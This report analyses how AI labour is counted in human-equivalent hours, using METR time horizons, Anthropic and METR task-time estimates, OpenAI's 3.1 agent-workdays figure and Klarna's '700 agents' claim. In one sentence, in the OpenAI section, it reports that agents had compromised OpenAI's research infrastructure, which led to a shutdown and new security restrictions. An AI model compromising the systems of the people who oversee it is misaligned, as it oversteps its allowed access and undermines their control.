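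There are few timings for very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the long tasks in METR's suite more often have guessed times than measured ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks with far longer estimated human times. These guesses strongly affect total hours, since a single 200-hour project counts for as much as all 300 bug fixes in the example above.

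### Why a time horizon isn't an amount of work

METR uses these human times to calculate each model's time horizon. The curve it fits can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The formula doesn't include the model's running time, which is typically several times shorter than a person's on tasks the model completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It also leaves out the number of tasks the model did. Take a model with a 2-hour horizon whose chance of success reaches 80% on tasks a fifth as long, a typical gap in METR's data. That requires a β of about 0.86. Three customers each give the model tasks that would take people 120 hours in total:

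| Tasks assigned | Chance of success | Human hours delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 tasks of 6 minutes | 93% | 112 |
| 60 tasks of 2 hours | 50% | 60 |
| 15 tasks of 8 hours | 23% | 28 |

The same model, with the same horizon, delivers four times as many hours to the first customer as to the third, and none to a customer who never uses it.

When Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for METR's contractors as if they were a model, it came out at only about 1.5 hours, partly because many of them gave up early. The contractors can still do more than 1.5 hours of work in a day.

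A large total of hours also doesn't imply a long time horizon. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits easily among many people or many copies of a model. In a count of labor, it would still be 1,000 hours. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are also collections of shorter tasks, though dividing them up well can be a big job. The count of hours also depends on how people would have organized the work. If one person would need six months for a project but a team of five would finish it in two, the same output counts as either six person-months or ten.

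Even for single tasks, human time is an uneven guide to how difficult the work is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's method to 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

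That result is a problem for *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people from how well models do on them. This would save the expense of timing people for every new benchmark. But if models do about as well on a 2-minute task as on a 30-minute one, their scores can't be used to tell the two apart, and the estimated hours could be wrong by up to a factor of 15.

### Contractors and maintainers

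METR's contractors were skilled, but they came to each task with little background. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared contractors with *maintainers*, the people who look after that code. They timed both groups on four issues:

| Issue | Maintainer, minutes | Contractor, minutes | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
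| A | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 |
| B | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |
| C | 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 |
| D | 5 | 93 | 19 | 88 |
| Total | 35 | 356 | 10 | 321 |

Suppose an agent resolves 1,000 issues like these in a day. At the maintainers' average of 8.75 minutes, it did 146 hours of work and counts as 18 workers. At the contractors' average of 89 minutes, it did 1,483 hours and counts as 185 workers.

The real gap may be larger, because reviewers gave the contractor's solution to issue B only 0.25 out of 1, meaning it needed changes before anyone could use it. But four small issues from one repository are very little evidence, and the tenfold ratio almost certainly doesn't hold for longer tasks.

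This may be because the contractors needed a fixed amount of time to learn their way around. As the last column shows, they took about 80 minutes longer on every issue, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. If the extra time stayed at 80 minutes, a contractor would take 17 times as long as a maintainer on a 5-minute fix, 1.7 times as long on a 2-hour one and only 3% longer on a 40-hour project.

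A comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, shows a similar pattern. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors tried four problems rated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two problems rated at one to four hours each took them between two and three hours, as expected. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* again attributes this to the time spent getting to know the code, which is a large share of the total on short tasks and a smaller share on long ones.

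People probably need somewhat more time to get oriented on larger projects. In *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guesses that someone who already knew the background would be two to four times as fast on a month-long task, or might be no faster.

The figure of 185 workers is also doubtful because it includes the 80 minutes for every issue, as though the company hired a new contractor each time. A contractor who worked on all 1,000 issues would know the code after the first few and would soon work at a pace closer to a maintainer's.

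METR says that people should think of its 2-hour tasks as work a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. This is a sensible standard for predicting what AI can do, because on METR's own issues the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. Issue D, for example, involved writing simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer under five minutes, but none of the three models METR tested completed it in about 30 runs.

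A company that wants to know how much labor its agents replaced should usually count the hours its maintainers would have needed, because they would have done the work. Contractors' hours make sense if the company would have hired a freelancer for a single job.

### Estimates from conversations

Hiring people to redo millions of everyday tasks is impractical, so Anthropic had Claude estimate the human time. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company sampled 100,000 conversations from its chat service. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, tools and background information would need to do the tasks completed in it. Claude also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including typing, reading and thinking.

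On average, the tasks would have taken a person 1.4 hours without AI. That makes 140,000 human-equivalent hours for the whole sample, or about 67 working years. Claude estimated that AI cut the time by about 80%, so a 1.4-hour task took about 17 minutes. The savings varied a lot. For one set of curriculum-planning tasks, Claude estimated 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, while checking diagnostic images took only 20% less time.

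Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate task times on 1,000 software tickets for which developers had recorded both an estimate and the actual hours. Claude saw only each ticket's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. Claude did noticeably worse than the developers on the correlation of the times' logarithms, which also reflects how far apart the times are, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.67. Giving Claude ten examples with their true times raised its log correlation slightly, to 0.48, but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

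This is a respectable result for ranking tasks by length, but it doesn't validate the total hours. If Claude doubled all its estimates, both correlations would stay the same, but the number of human-equivalent hours would double. Another check has the same limitation. Anthropic reworded its description of the reference person and found log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the resulting estimates. Claude was consistent about which tasks were longer, but it could still have overestimated all of them.

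Claude also compressed the range of times, overestimating short tasks and underestimating long ones, so the error in the total depends on the mix of short and long tasks. For example, nine tasks that take half an hour each and one that takes 20 hours add up to 24.5 hours. If Claude estimates one hour for each short task and 8 hours for the long one, its total is 17 hours, which is 31% too low even though nine of the ten estimates are double the true time. Without the long task, its total would be double the true figure. Across all the tickets, Claude tended to overestimate.

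The 80% saving has its own problem, because it compares the time an imagined professional would take without AI with the time the actual user took with Claude. If a shop owner spends 15 minutes getting Claude to draft a lease that a lawyer could have written in an hour, the calculation gives a saving of 75%. But without Claude, the shop owner might have spent ten hours on the lease, paid the lawyer, or copied last year's lease in five minutes, and the saving would be different in each case.

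Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can't see what happens after a conversation ends, so the time with AI leaves out any later checking and rewriting. The study also makes no deduction for tasks Claude failed, though Anthropic added this correction in later work.

### Estimates from agents' logs

Coding agents leave better evidence than chats do, because their logs include the code they wrote and often show whether the user accepted it. In February 2026, METR published a study of 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January. One OpenAI model, GPT-4o, shortened the transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the *net successful output*. GPT-5 had instructions to count no time for:

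- work that the user rejected
- requests that the user dropped in favor of something else
- setting up and managing the agents
- explaining code that the agent had just written
- fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would have avoided.

If a user asks for one feature, then changes their mind and gets another, only the second counts. If the agent writes a ten-page design document, GPT-5 should count the time needed to arrive at the design, not the time needed to write ten pages. This is close to the accepted hours defined earlier, except that GPT-5 had to infer acceptance from what the user typed next. Moving to a new topic without complaint counted as approval. GPT-5 also tended to assume success when users simply quit a session, although its instructions said to count nothing if the agent had tried and failed before the user left.

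To measure the time people spent, METR divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who types at 2:03 and again at 2:48 is counted as spending 20 minutes, whether they studied the agent's code in between or took a break. A window counts only once even if the person is directing four agents, so running agents in parallel raises the time savings factor.

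The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The table shows the central estimate for each person. The last column multiplies that estimate by the person's average hours per day and number of active days to give a rough total for the month.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours per active day | Active days | Human-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
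| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 26 | 3,420 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 19 | 490 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 18 | 350 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 11 | 80 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 20 | 200 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 20 | 200 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 11 | 30 |

The completed tasks total about 4,800 human hours. At 173 hours per working month, seven people with coding agents seem to have done the work of 28 full-time engineers, and one of them accounts for 20 of the 28. That person worked with Claude Code for nearly 300 hours in January, often with more than ten sessions open, and sometimes left agents running unattended for hours. Generalizing from these seven staff to a larger company would therefore mean relying mostly on one person's habits.

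METR doesn't publish such a total, and the study's author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower than even the time savings factors suggest. One reason is that GPT-5 seems to have overestimated how long the work would have taken a person without AI. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by staff. Four people estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another 8 from the finished code changes and the issues they addressed. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff estimates, but most were higher. When several staff members estimated their own speedup at the end of a day, every answer was below METR's central estimate for that person.

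The log correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the human ones was 0.83. METR points out that this is higher than the 0.67 that developers achieved on the software tickets, but the two numbers measure different things. The developers' estimates were compared with the hours people had actually worked, while GPT-5's were compared only with other estimates. No one in the METR study did the tasks without AI, so any error shared by GPT-5 and the staff would raise the correlation. GPT-5 also had access to the finished code, which should make estimating much easier.

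### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

People with a fast, cheap assistant use it for some tasks they would otherwise skip. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done without it. In METR's own sample, one staff member judged that this was true of 3.5 of 8 code changes. Those changes made up about 44% of the total by number and about 47% by estimated human time.

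The most extreme transcript in METR's study is probably a case of this. A user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools for organizing knowledge. GPT-5 estimated that a person would need 785 minutes, or about 13 hours, which gave a time savings factor of 196. Most engineers would look at three or four tools and pick one, so the agent replaced perhaps two hours of labor.

The extra work still has some value. As a rough range, it is presumably worth less than the hours it would have taken without AI, but at least the hours people chose to spend on it with AI.

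Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours with an agent and gets 100 human-equivalent hours of output, a time savings factor of five. If 47 of the 100 are extra work, and the factor is the same for all the tasks, the extra work took 9.4 hours of the engineer's time. It is therefore worth between 9.4 and 47 hours, and the whole output is worth between 62 and 100. Dividing by 20 gives a productivity gain of 3.1 to 5 times. The true figure could be near the top if most of the extra tasks were almost worth doing without the agent, or near the bottom if they were worth little more than the time the engineer spent on them, as polishing charts for an internal meeting might be.

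### Tasks chosen because AI is good at them

Most people give AI the jobs they expect it to do well, so the time savings factor for those jobs is a poor guide to the rest of their work. A total of human-equivalent hours can still be right, since it covers only tasks that the AI did. Staff member G used Claude Code for a little over an hour on 11 days of the month, and a factor of 2.1 for those hours doesn't show what would have happened if G had used Claude Code for everything. In METR's controlled trials, by contrast, the tasks developers did with AI were chosen at random.

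Benchmarks have a similar bias, because automatic scoring requires a clear right answer. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The gap between benchmarks and office work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work.

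### Tasks that people can't do, or wouldn't do that way

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Finding one sentence in 10 million words of text is an example. At the reading speed used earlier, 238 words a minute, a person would need about 700 hours to read it all. An agent that did this three times a week would count as a team of more than 50 people. But a company would build an index or use a keyword search, or manage without the sentence if those didn't work, rather than employ 50 people to read the same archive repeatedly.

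Other tasks can't be done by a person in any number of hours. A person can't answer 5,000 customers in the same second, and a programmer who can't follow a certain proof today may not be able to follow it after ten years of trying. When no contractor completes a task, METR has to estimate its length, but the missing time is visible in the data. In the study of conversations, Claude had to give a number of hours and couldn't reply that a professional would be unable to do the task. Such tasks can therefore enter a total as 5 hours or 500, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. Analysts could avoid this by letting the model answer "no person could do this" and reporting the number of those tasks separately, instead of their hours.

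## What do companies' own counts of AI workers measure?

OpenAI and Klarna, a Swedish payments company, have published two of the best-known company figures for AI labor. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long its agents ran. Klarna says its customer service chatbot does the work of "700 full-time agents", which is the number of contractors it decided it could do without. Neither company calculated its figure by adding up human hours task by task. Both have published enough other figures for an outsider to check some of the arithmetic.

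### What goes into OpenAI's 3.1

The figure of 3.1 means that in mid-August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

On the human side of the ratio, OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a "researcher," including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. If a quarter of them never used an agent, the others would average 4.1 agent-workdays each. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours its staff work. If they work ten hours a day instead of eight, the agents ran for about 2.5 hours for every hour that people worked. The data cover most but not all agent use, so the agents' total is probably somewhat too low.

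It is also unclear whether the 3.1 includes subagents. OpenAI says it includes them in a different figure, the share of researchers who run four or more agents at once. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, says the 3.1 includes them too, but cites another news outlet. If a researcher runs one agent for two hours, and it runs five subagents for the same two hours, the total is 2 agent-hours without the subagents and 12 with them.

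Individual researchers differ widely from the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, while the 90th-percentile researcher used more than $7,000. If spending follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $3,800 a day and the top tenth of researchers account for about three quarters of the total. Running time is probably skewed too, though perhaps less. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June the top 1% of daily Codex users at the company each regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays. A typical researcher may therefore have run far fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays.

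OpenAI could have used the spending figures to claim a much larger workforce. The analyst jobs at SemiAnalysis suggested that the tokens to do a day of human work cost $7 to $30. At that rate, $600 buys 20 to 86 days of work, so the median researcher would have the equivalent of at least 20 workers. That claim would be less well supported than the 3.1 figure, because AI research probably takes more tokens per hour of human work than routine analysis does, and the $600 includes failed attempts.

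### Why 3.1 isn't a threefold gain in research

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and a human could take more or less time to do the same work.

If agents work four times as fast as people and half of their running time produces usable work, 3.1 agent-workdays produce 6.2 human workdays of output. If they work only as fast as people and a fifth of their time produces usable work, they produce 0.6. OpenAI hasn't published the speed or the usable share, so its figure is compatible with either result.

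Even 6.2 days of output wouldn't make research six times as fast, because the agents do much more of some kinds of work than others. OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents used by research activity, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs and other experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. Token counts may understate planning, since a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, but OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

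When an agent monitors an experiment, its running time can overstate the human labor it replaces. A person responsible for an overnight experiment might check it four times, for five minutes each. If an agent watches it for eight hours and OpenAI counts waiting time, the total includes a full agent-workday for a task that would have taken a person 20 minutes.

The data on success are also incomplete. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups, but they exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeed at 60 tasks, fail at 20 and have unclear outcomes on another 20, the reported rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%.

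People also had to step in during many of the successes, including over half of those in the four-to-eight-hour group. (Kahn describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, but the hours are the estimated human time.)

Other figures in the report come closer to showing a gain. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity also grew significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Changes in internal support are better evidence. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the difference. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. The people who used to answer those questions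 presumably got some of their time back, although OpenAI doesn't say how many hours.

The timing of the measurement may also matter. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then added security restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit them. Any agents that helped with these changes would have added to the running time in mid-August without advancing the research.

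OpenAI itself calls its measurements preliminary and says that overall progress probably won't keep up with them. It expects that as agents take over more tasks, the ones hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and hold up the rest, and that limited computing capacity may also hold up work. The company still thinks the figures fit its staff's impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research.

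OpenAI says it published the data because the public needs to know how much AI has begun to help build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. It hopes other companies will publish similar data and that the field will agree on standards of measurement. It also says the law should require companies to track recursive self-improvement publicly. OpenAI also uses the number commercially, repeating it in its essay for businesses.

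### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna (2024) announced in February that its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's models, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents", meaning human customer service agents. It also said customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

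The volume and the headcount imply a surprisingly fast human worker. Dividing 2.3 million chats by 700 gives about 3,290 per worker per month. At 160 working hours a month, that leaves 2.9 minutes for each chat. If a human agent spent 11 minutes on every chat and handled one at a time, the same volume would take

2.3 million × 11 ÷ (160 × 60) ≈ 2,600 workers

Klarna could therefore have announced a number almost four times as large.

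The main explanation is that the 11 minutes measure how long the customer spends in the chat. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski said that human agents often have several chats open, so customers wait while the agent answers someone else. He put the average chat at about 14 minutes. An agent with four chats open for 11 minutes averages 2.75 minutes on each, close to the 2.9 that Klarna's figures imply. With breaks and quiet periods, the agent would need to handle closer to five chats at once.

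But Klarna doesn't seem to have calculated the 700 from chat times. Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company usually needed about 3,000 agents, all working for outside contractors, and now needed 700 fewer. The AI was handling two thirds of the chats, but the need for human agents had fallen by less than a quarter.

If the 2.3 million chats were two thirds of the total, customers were starting about 3.45 million a month. Shared among 3,000 agents, that is 1,150 each, and at that pace the AI's share would have kept 2,000 agents busy. The same month of chats therefore gives very different headcounts:

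| Method | Workers |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the number of contractors Klarna needed | 700 |
| Average number of chats per contractor | 2,000 |
| 11 minutes per chat, one at a time | 2,600 |
| 14 minutes per chat, one at a time | 3,400 |

The gap between 700 and 2,000 probably exists because the AI got the easier questions. Siemiatkowski's example of a common one is "Hey, did I pay Klarna?", which takes a person very little time to answer, while a dispute over a missing package can require evidence and emails from both the customer and the shop. The contractors may also have done work other than chats. Some conversations may count as the AI's even though a person finished them. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant and found that it recited documentation and quickly passed the conversation on to human support (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people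 again*).

Klarna's method handles these problems better than a calculation from chat times would. If customers come back because the AI gave a useless answer, or if the AI passes hard cases to people, Klarna needs more contractors and the count goes down. In that respect, Klarna's figure of 700 is closer to net labor saved than OpenAI's 3.1. But Klarna attributes the whole reduction in contractors to the AI, and it hasn't published the staffing records that would show what else changed.

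Klarna's accounts provide a rough check. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, reported from Klarna's stock market listing filing that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million in the year after. Something other than the assistant was clearly cutting costs in 2023, though it may have included AI, since Klarna had already given its human agents an AI tool to help them work faster.

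Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents, which is a plausible price for a contractor. But Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for contractors and what it now expected to spend, so a generous budget would make the saving look larger.

### More workers from fewer chats

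In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people (Kantrowitz 2025, *Klarna CEO*). That is 1,625 errands per worker a month, or 5.9 minutes per errand, twice the time implied by the 2024 figures.

Klarna's explanation is that the assistant had learned to handle harder questions, such as why the company had turned a customer down for a service. Harder work is a good reason to raise the count, and a measure based only on volume would miss it. But an errand may not be the same as a conversation, since a customer can start several conversations about one problem. Klarna said the assistant was still handling two thirds of chats, so if the units were the same, total chats would have fallen from 3.45 million to 1.95 million a month, which is implausible for a growing company. Nobody outside Klarna can tell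 how much of the change from 2.9 to 5.9 minutes comes from harder work and how much from a different unit.

By November 2025 Klarna put the count at 853 agents and the savings at $60 million. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, pointed out that customer service and operations had nevertheless cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. The savings claim could still be true, because costs rose 19% while the number of active customers rose 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. But the saving is relative to what Klarna thinks it would have spent without AI, which nobody can observe.

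None of these counts includes a deduction for worse service. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which had led to "lower quality". The company began recruiting human agents again, starting with two freelancers, so that customers could always reach a person. Many news outlets reported this as a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that they were wrong and that Klarna was giving the assistant more work, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". Klarna can both recruit human agents and give the assistant more work, because two freelancers are very few compared with 800 digital workers.

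How much quality suffered is disputed. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained about generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the AI as with its human agents. But the two groups ask different things, and someone checking whether a payment went through is presumably easier to please than someone whose package never came. Equal satisfaction scores could therefore hide worse service from the AI.

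By 2026, Klarna was describing AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience". Customer Experience Dive reports that the company was recruiting some of its customers as agents who can work when they like. In February, Fortune (2026) put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 800 human workers, slightly below the 853 of three months earlier, perhaps because someone rounded the figure.

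In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna used revenue per employee as a different measure of AI's effect on its efficiency. It had reached $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 figure. This measure can't confirm the count of 853, because it excludes contractors. Replacing every contractor with AI would leave revenue per employee unchanged, and moving employees' work to contractors would raise it.

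### What a company would have to disclose

A company that counts AI workers by running time would need to say whether the total includes subagents and waiting time, and whose working hours it uses for comparison. The median running time per person would show whether a few heavy users account for most of the total. OpenAI has published part of this information. To convert running time into labor, it would also have to take a random sample of its agents' tasks and report how many hours people would have needed to produce the same usable output, and how many hours people spent helping the agents.

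A customer service count needs four numbers:

workers = V × s × m ÷ h

where V is the number of chats per month, s the share that the AI resolves without a person, m the minutes of labor a person would have spent on each of those chats, and h the minutes per month that one worker spends on chats. Klarna has published only V. If h is 160 hours, or 9,600 minutes, its 2024 figures fit an assistant that resolved every chat and saved 2.9 minutes on each. They fit equally well if it resolved half of them and saved 5.8 minutes on each.

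If a company counts contractors it no longer needs, as Klarna did, it should publish how many it used each month before and after the launch, along with the total number of customer contacts. Outsiders could then see whether the number of contractors was already falling and whether demand had changed. The company should also keep the same unit from year to year, or publish both units for one month when it switches.

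The hardest number to get is m, because nobody times a person on chats that the AI handles. Klarna could measure it by sending a random 1% of those chats to human agents and recording the working time. If the claim of 700 agents was right, the test would need about seven.

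## How should the count allow for errors, checking and management?

An analyst can estimate the net hours saved from how often the AI succeeds and how much of people's time it takes up.

For a single task, let h be the hours a person would need, p the chance that the agent succeeds, and c the hours of human overhead (briefing, steering and checking). If the agent fails, the person notices and does the task from scratch. On average, the person then spends c + (1 − p)h hours instead of h, so

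net hours saved = h − c − (1 − p)h = p·h − c

Take ten 4-hour tasks, with a 70% success rate and half an hour of overhead on each:

| Step | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gross human-equivalent hours | 10 × 4 | 40 |
| Accepted hours | 70% of 40 | 28 |
| Net hours saved | 28 − 10 × 0.5 | 23 |

A company that converted the 40 gross hours into workers would get a headcount 74% higher than if it used the 23 net hours.

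The person breaks even when the success rate equals c ÷ h. With half an hour of overhead on a 4-hour task, that is 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts. If the overhead takes two hours, it rises to 50%, and at 70% success the ten tasks save only 8 hours. An unreliable agent can therefore save time on long jobs that are quick to check, and a fairly reliable one may not save any on a ten-minute job.

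The formula compares delegating a task with doing it oneself. A manager choosing between an agent and an employee should deduct only the overhead the agent requires beyond the employee's, since employees also need instructions and make mistakes.

### Failures that nobody catches

Sometimes the person accepts work that is wrong. If u is the share of failures that slip through, and D is the number of hours each of them costs on top of redoing the task, then

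net hours saved = p·h − c − (1 − p)·u·D

In the example, three of the ten tasks fail. If one of those failures goes unnoticed and takes 30 hours to trace and repair, the saving of 23 hours becomes a loss of 7. D varies enormously. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet does no harm if nobody uses the result, but it could lose a company a lot of money if the company uses it to set prices. An average over a few ordinary weeks will probably miss the rare errors with a large D.

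More careful checking lowers u but raises c. Another half hour of checking per task is worth it if it prevents a 30-hour error at least once in every 60 tasks.

### When to try again

Instead of redoing a failed task by hand, the person can have the agent try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success and needs the same overhead, allowing up to n attempts gives

net hours saved = (p·h − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] ÷ p

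The second part of the formula is the average number of attempts, so retrying until the agent succeeds multiplies the gain or loss from a single attempt by that number. At 70% success and half an hour of overhead, retrying raises the saving on the ten tasks from 23 hours to 33. At 40% success and two hours of overhead, it increases the loss from 4 hours to 10.

Retries are most useful when a computer can check the results, as with software tests or formal proofs. Each attempt then takes almost no human time, so even an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can be useful.

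The check also has to be accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt in eight, and an automatic test passes every correct result but also a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 80 attempts, 10 correct results and 7 wrong ones will pass. If the agent keeps trying until the test passes, 41% of the results it delivers will be wrong. If it tries once and a person redoes whatever the test rejects, fewer than 9% will be wrong.

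Real attempts at a task aren't independent either. A model that has failed a task once will often fail it again, although a person who sees what went wrong can write better instructions.

### Anthropic's correction for failures

Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over ten years. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) adjusted the time savings behind that estimate for Claude's chance of success. The gain fell to 1.2 points for tasks from the company's chat service and to 1.0 for the typically harder tasks that businesses send to Claude through their own software.

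The correction may be too small, both because Claude judged its own success and because multiplying the time saved by the success rate gives p(h − c), which leaves out the time people spend on failed attempts. If c is a fifth of h, in line with the 80% time saving Anthropic found in its earlier study, using p·h − c instead would lower the 1.2 points to about 1.05.

The success rate also depends on how much help people give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, succeeds on 50% of 2-hour tasks in METR's tests. Anthropic found that it reached 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours in businesses' software and about 19 hours in the chat service. Some of the difference arises because users tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to do successfully. They can also break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, so some of the extra success is due to the time they put in.

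An analyst who combines the success rate of a closely supervised agent with the overhead of an unsupervised one credits the agent with the benefit of human help but leaves out the labor of supervising it. The same error can arise with OpenAI's reported success rates, because people intervened in many of the successes.

### Whole tasks judged by professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured both success and checking time on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. For 220 of them, experts compared unlabeled work from an AI and a professional. The professionals had taken an average of 404 minutes per task, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes.

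GPT-5 finished about 90 times as fast as the professionals. But its work beat theirs only 39% of the time, and a person would have to review all of it and redo the rest:

0.39 × 404 − 109 − 4.5 ≈ 44 minutes saved per task

The 4.5 minutes are the model's running time. On these figures, a professional who makes one attempt with GPT-5 works 1.12 times as fast as one without it, and 1.39 times as fast with unlimited retries. For GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, one attempt lowers the professional's speed to 0.87 times normal, and unlimited retries lower it to 0.46 times.

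The calculation uses a high standard: work counts as a failure unless it beats the professional's. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing entries as bad or catastrophic, and most of the others were good enough to use. If all usable work counted as a success, GPT-5's success rate would be at least 82% and the professional would work about 2.2 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that nobody reviews the professional's work. If that work received the same 109-minute review, the saving at the stricter standard would rise from 44 minutes to 87.

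Catastrophic errors, however, reduce the savings. Experts classed about 3% of the losing entries as catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. That is roughly one in 55 of all tasks. At 44 minutes saved per task, 55 tasks save about 40 hours, so if reviewers missed these errors and each one led to more than 40 hours of lost work, GPT-5 would save no time overall.

Newer models do much better. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. If ties count as successes and review still takes 109 minutes, a professional using GPT-5.5 would work about 2.4 times as fast as without it. Nearly two thirds of the remaining human time would go to review. With a model that never failed, the professional would work at most about 3.7 times as fast, unless people reviewed its work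 faster or stopped reviewing some of it.

### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a much lower estimate of how much work AI can do to a professional standard. The benchmark consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

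The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark launched. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 now passes 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 passes 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passes 6.3%.

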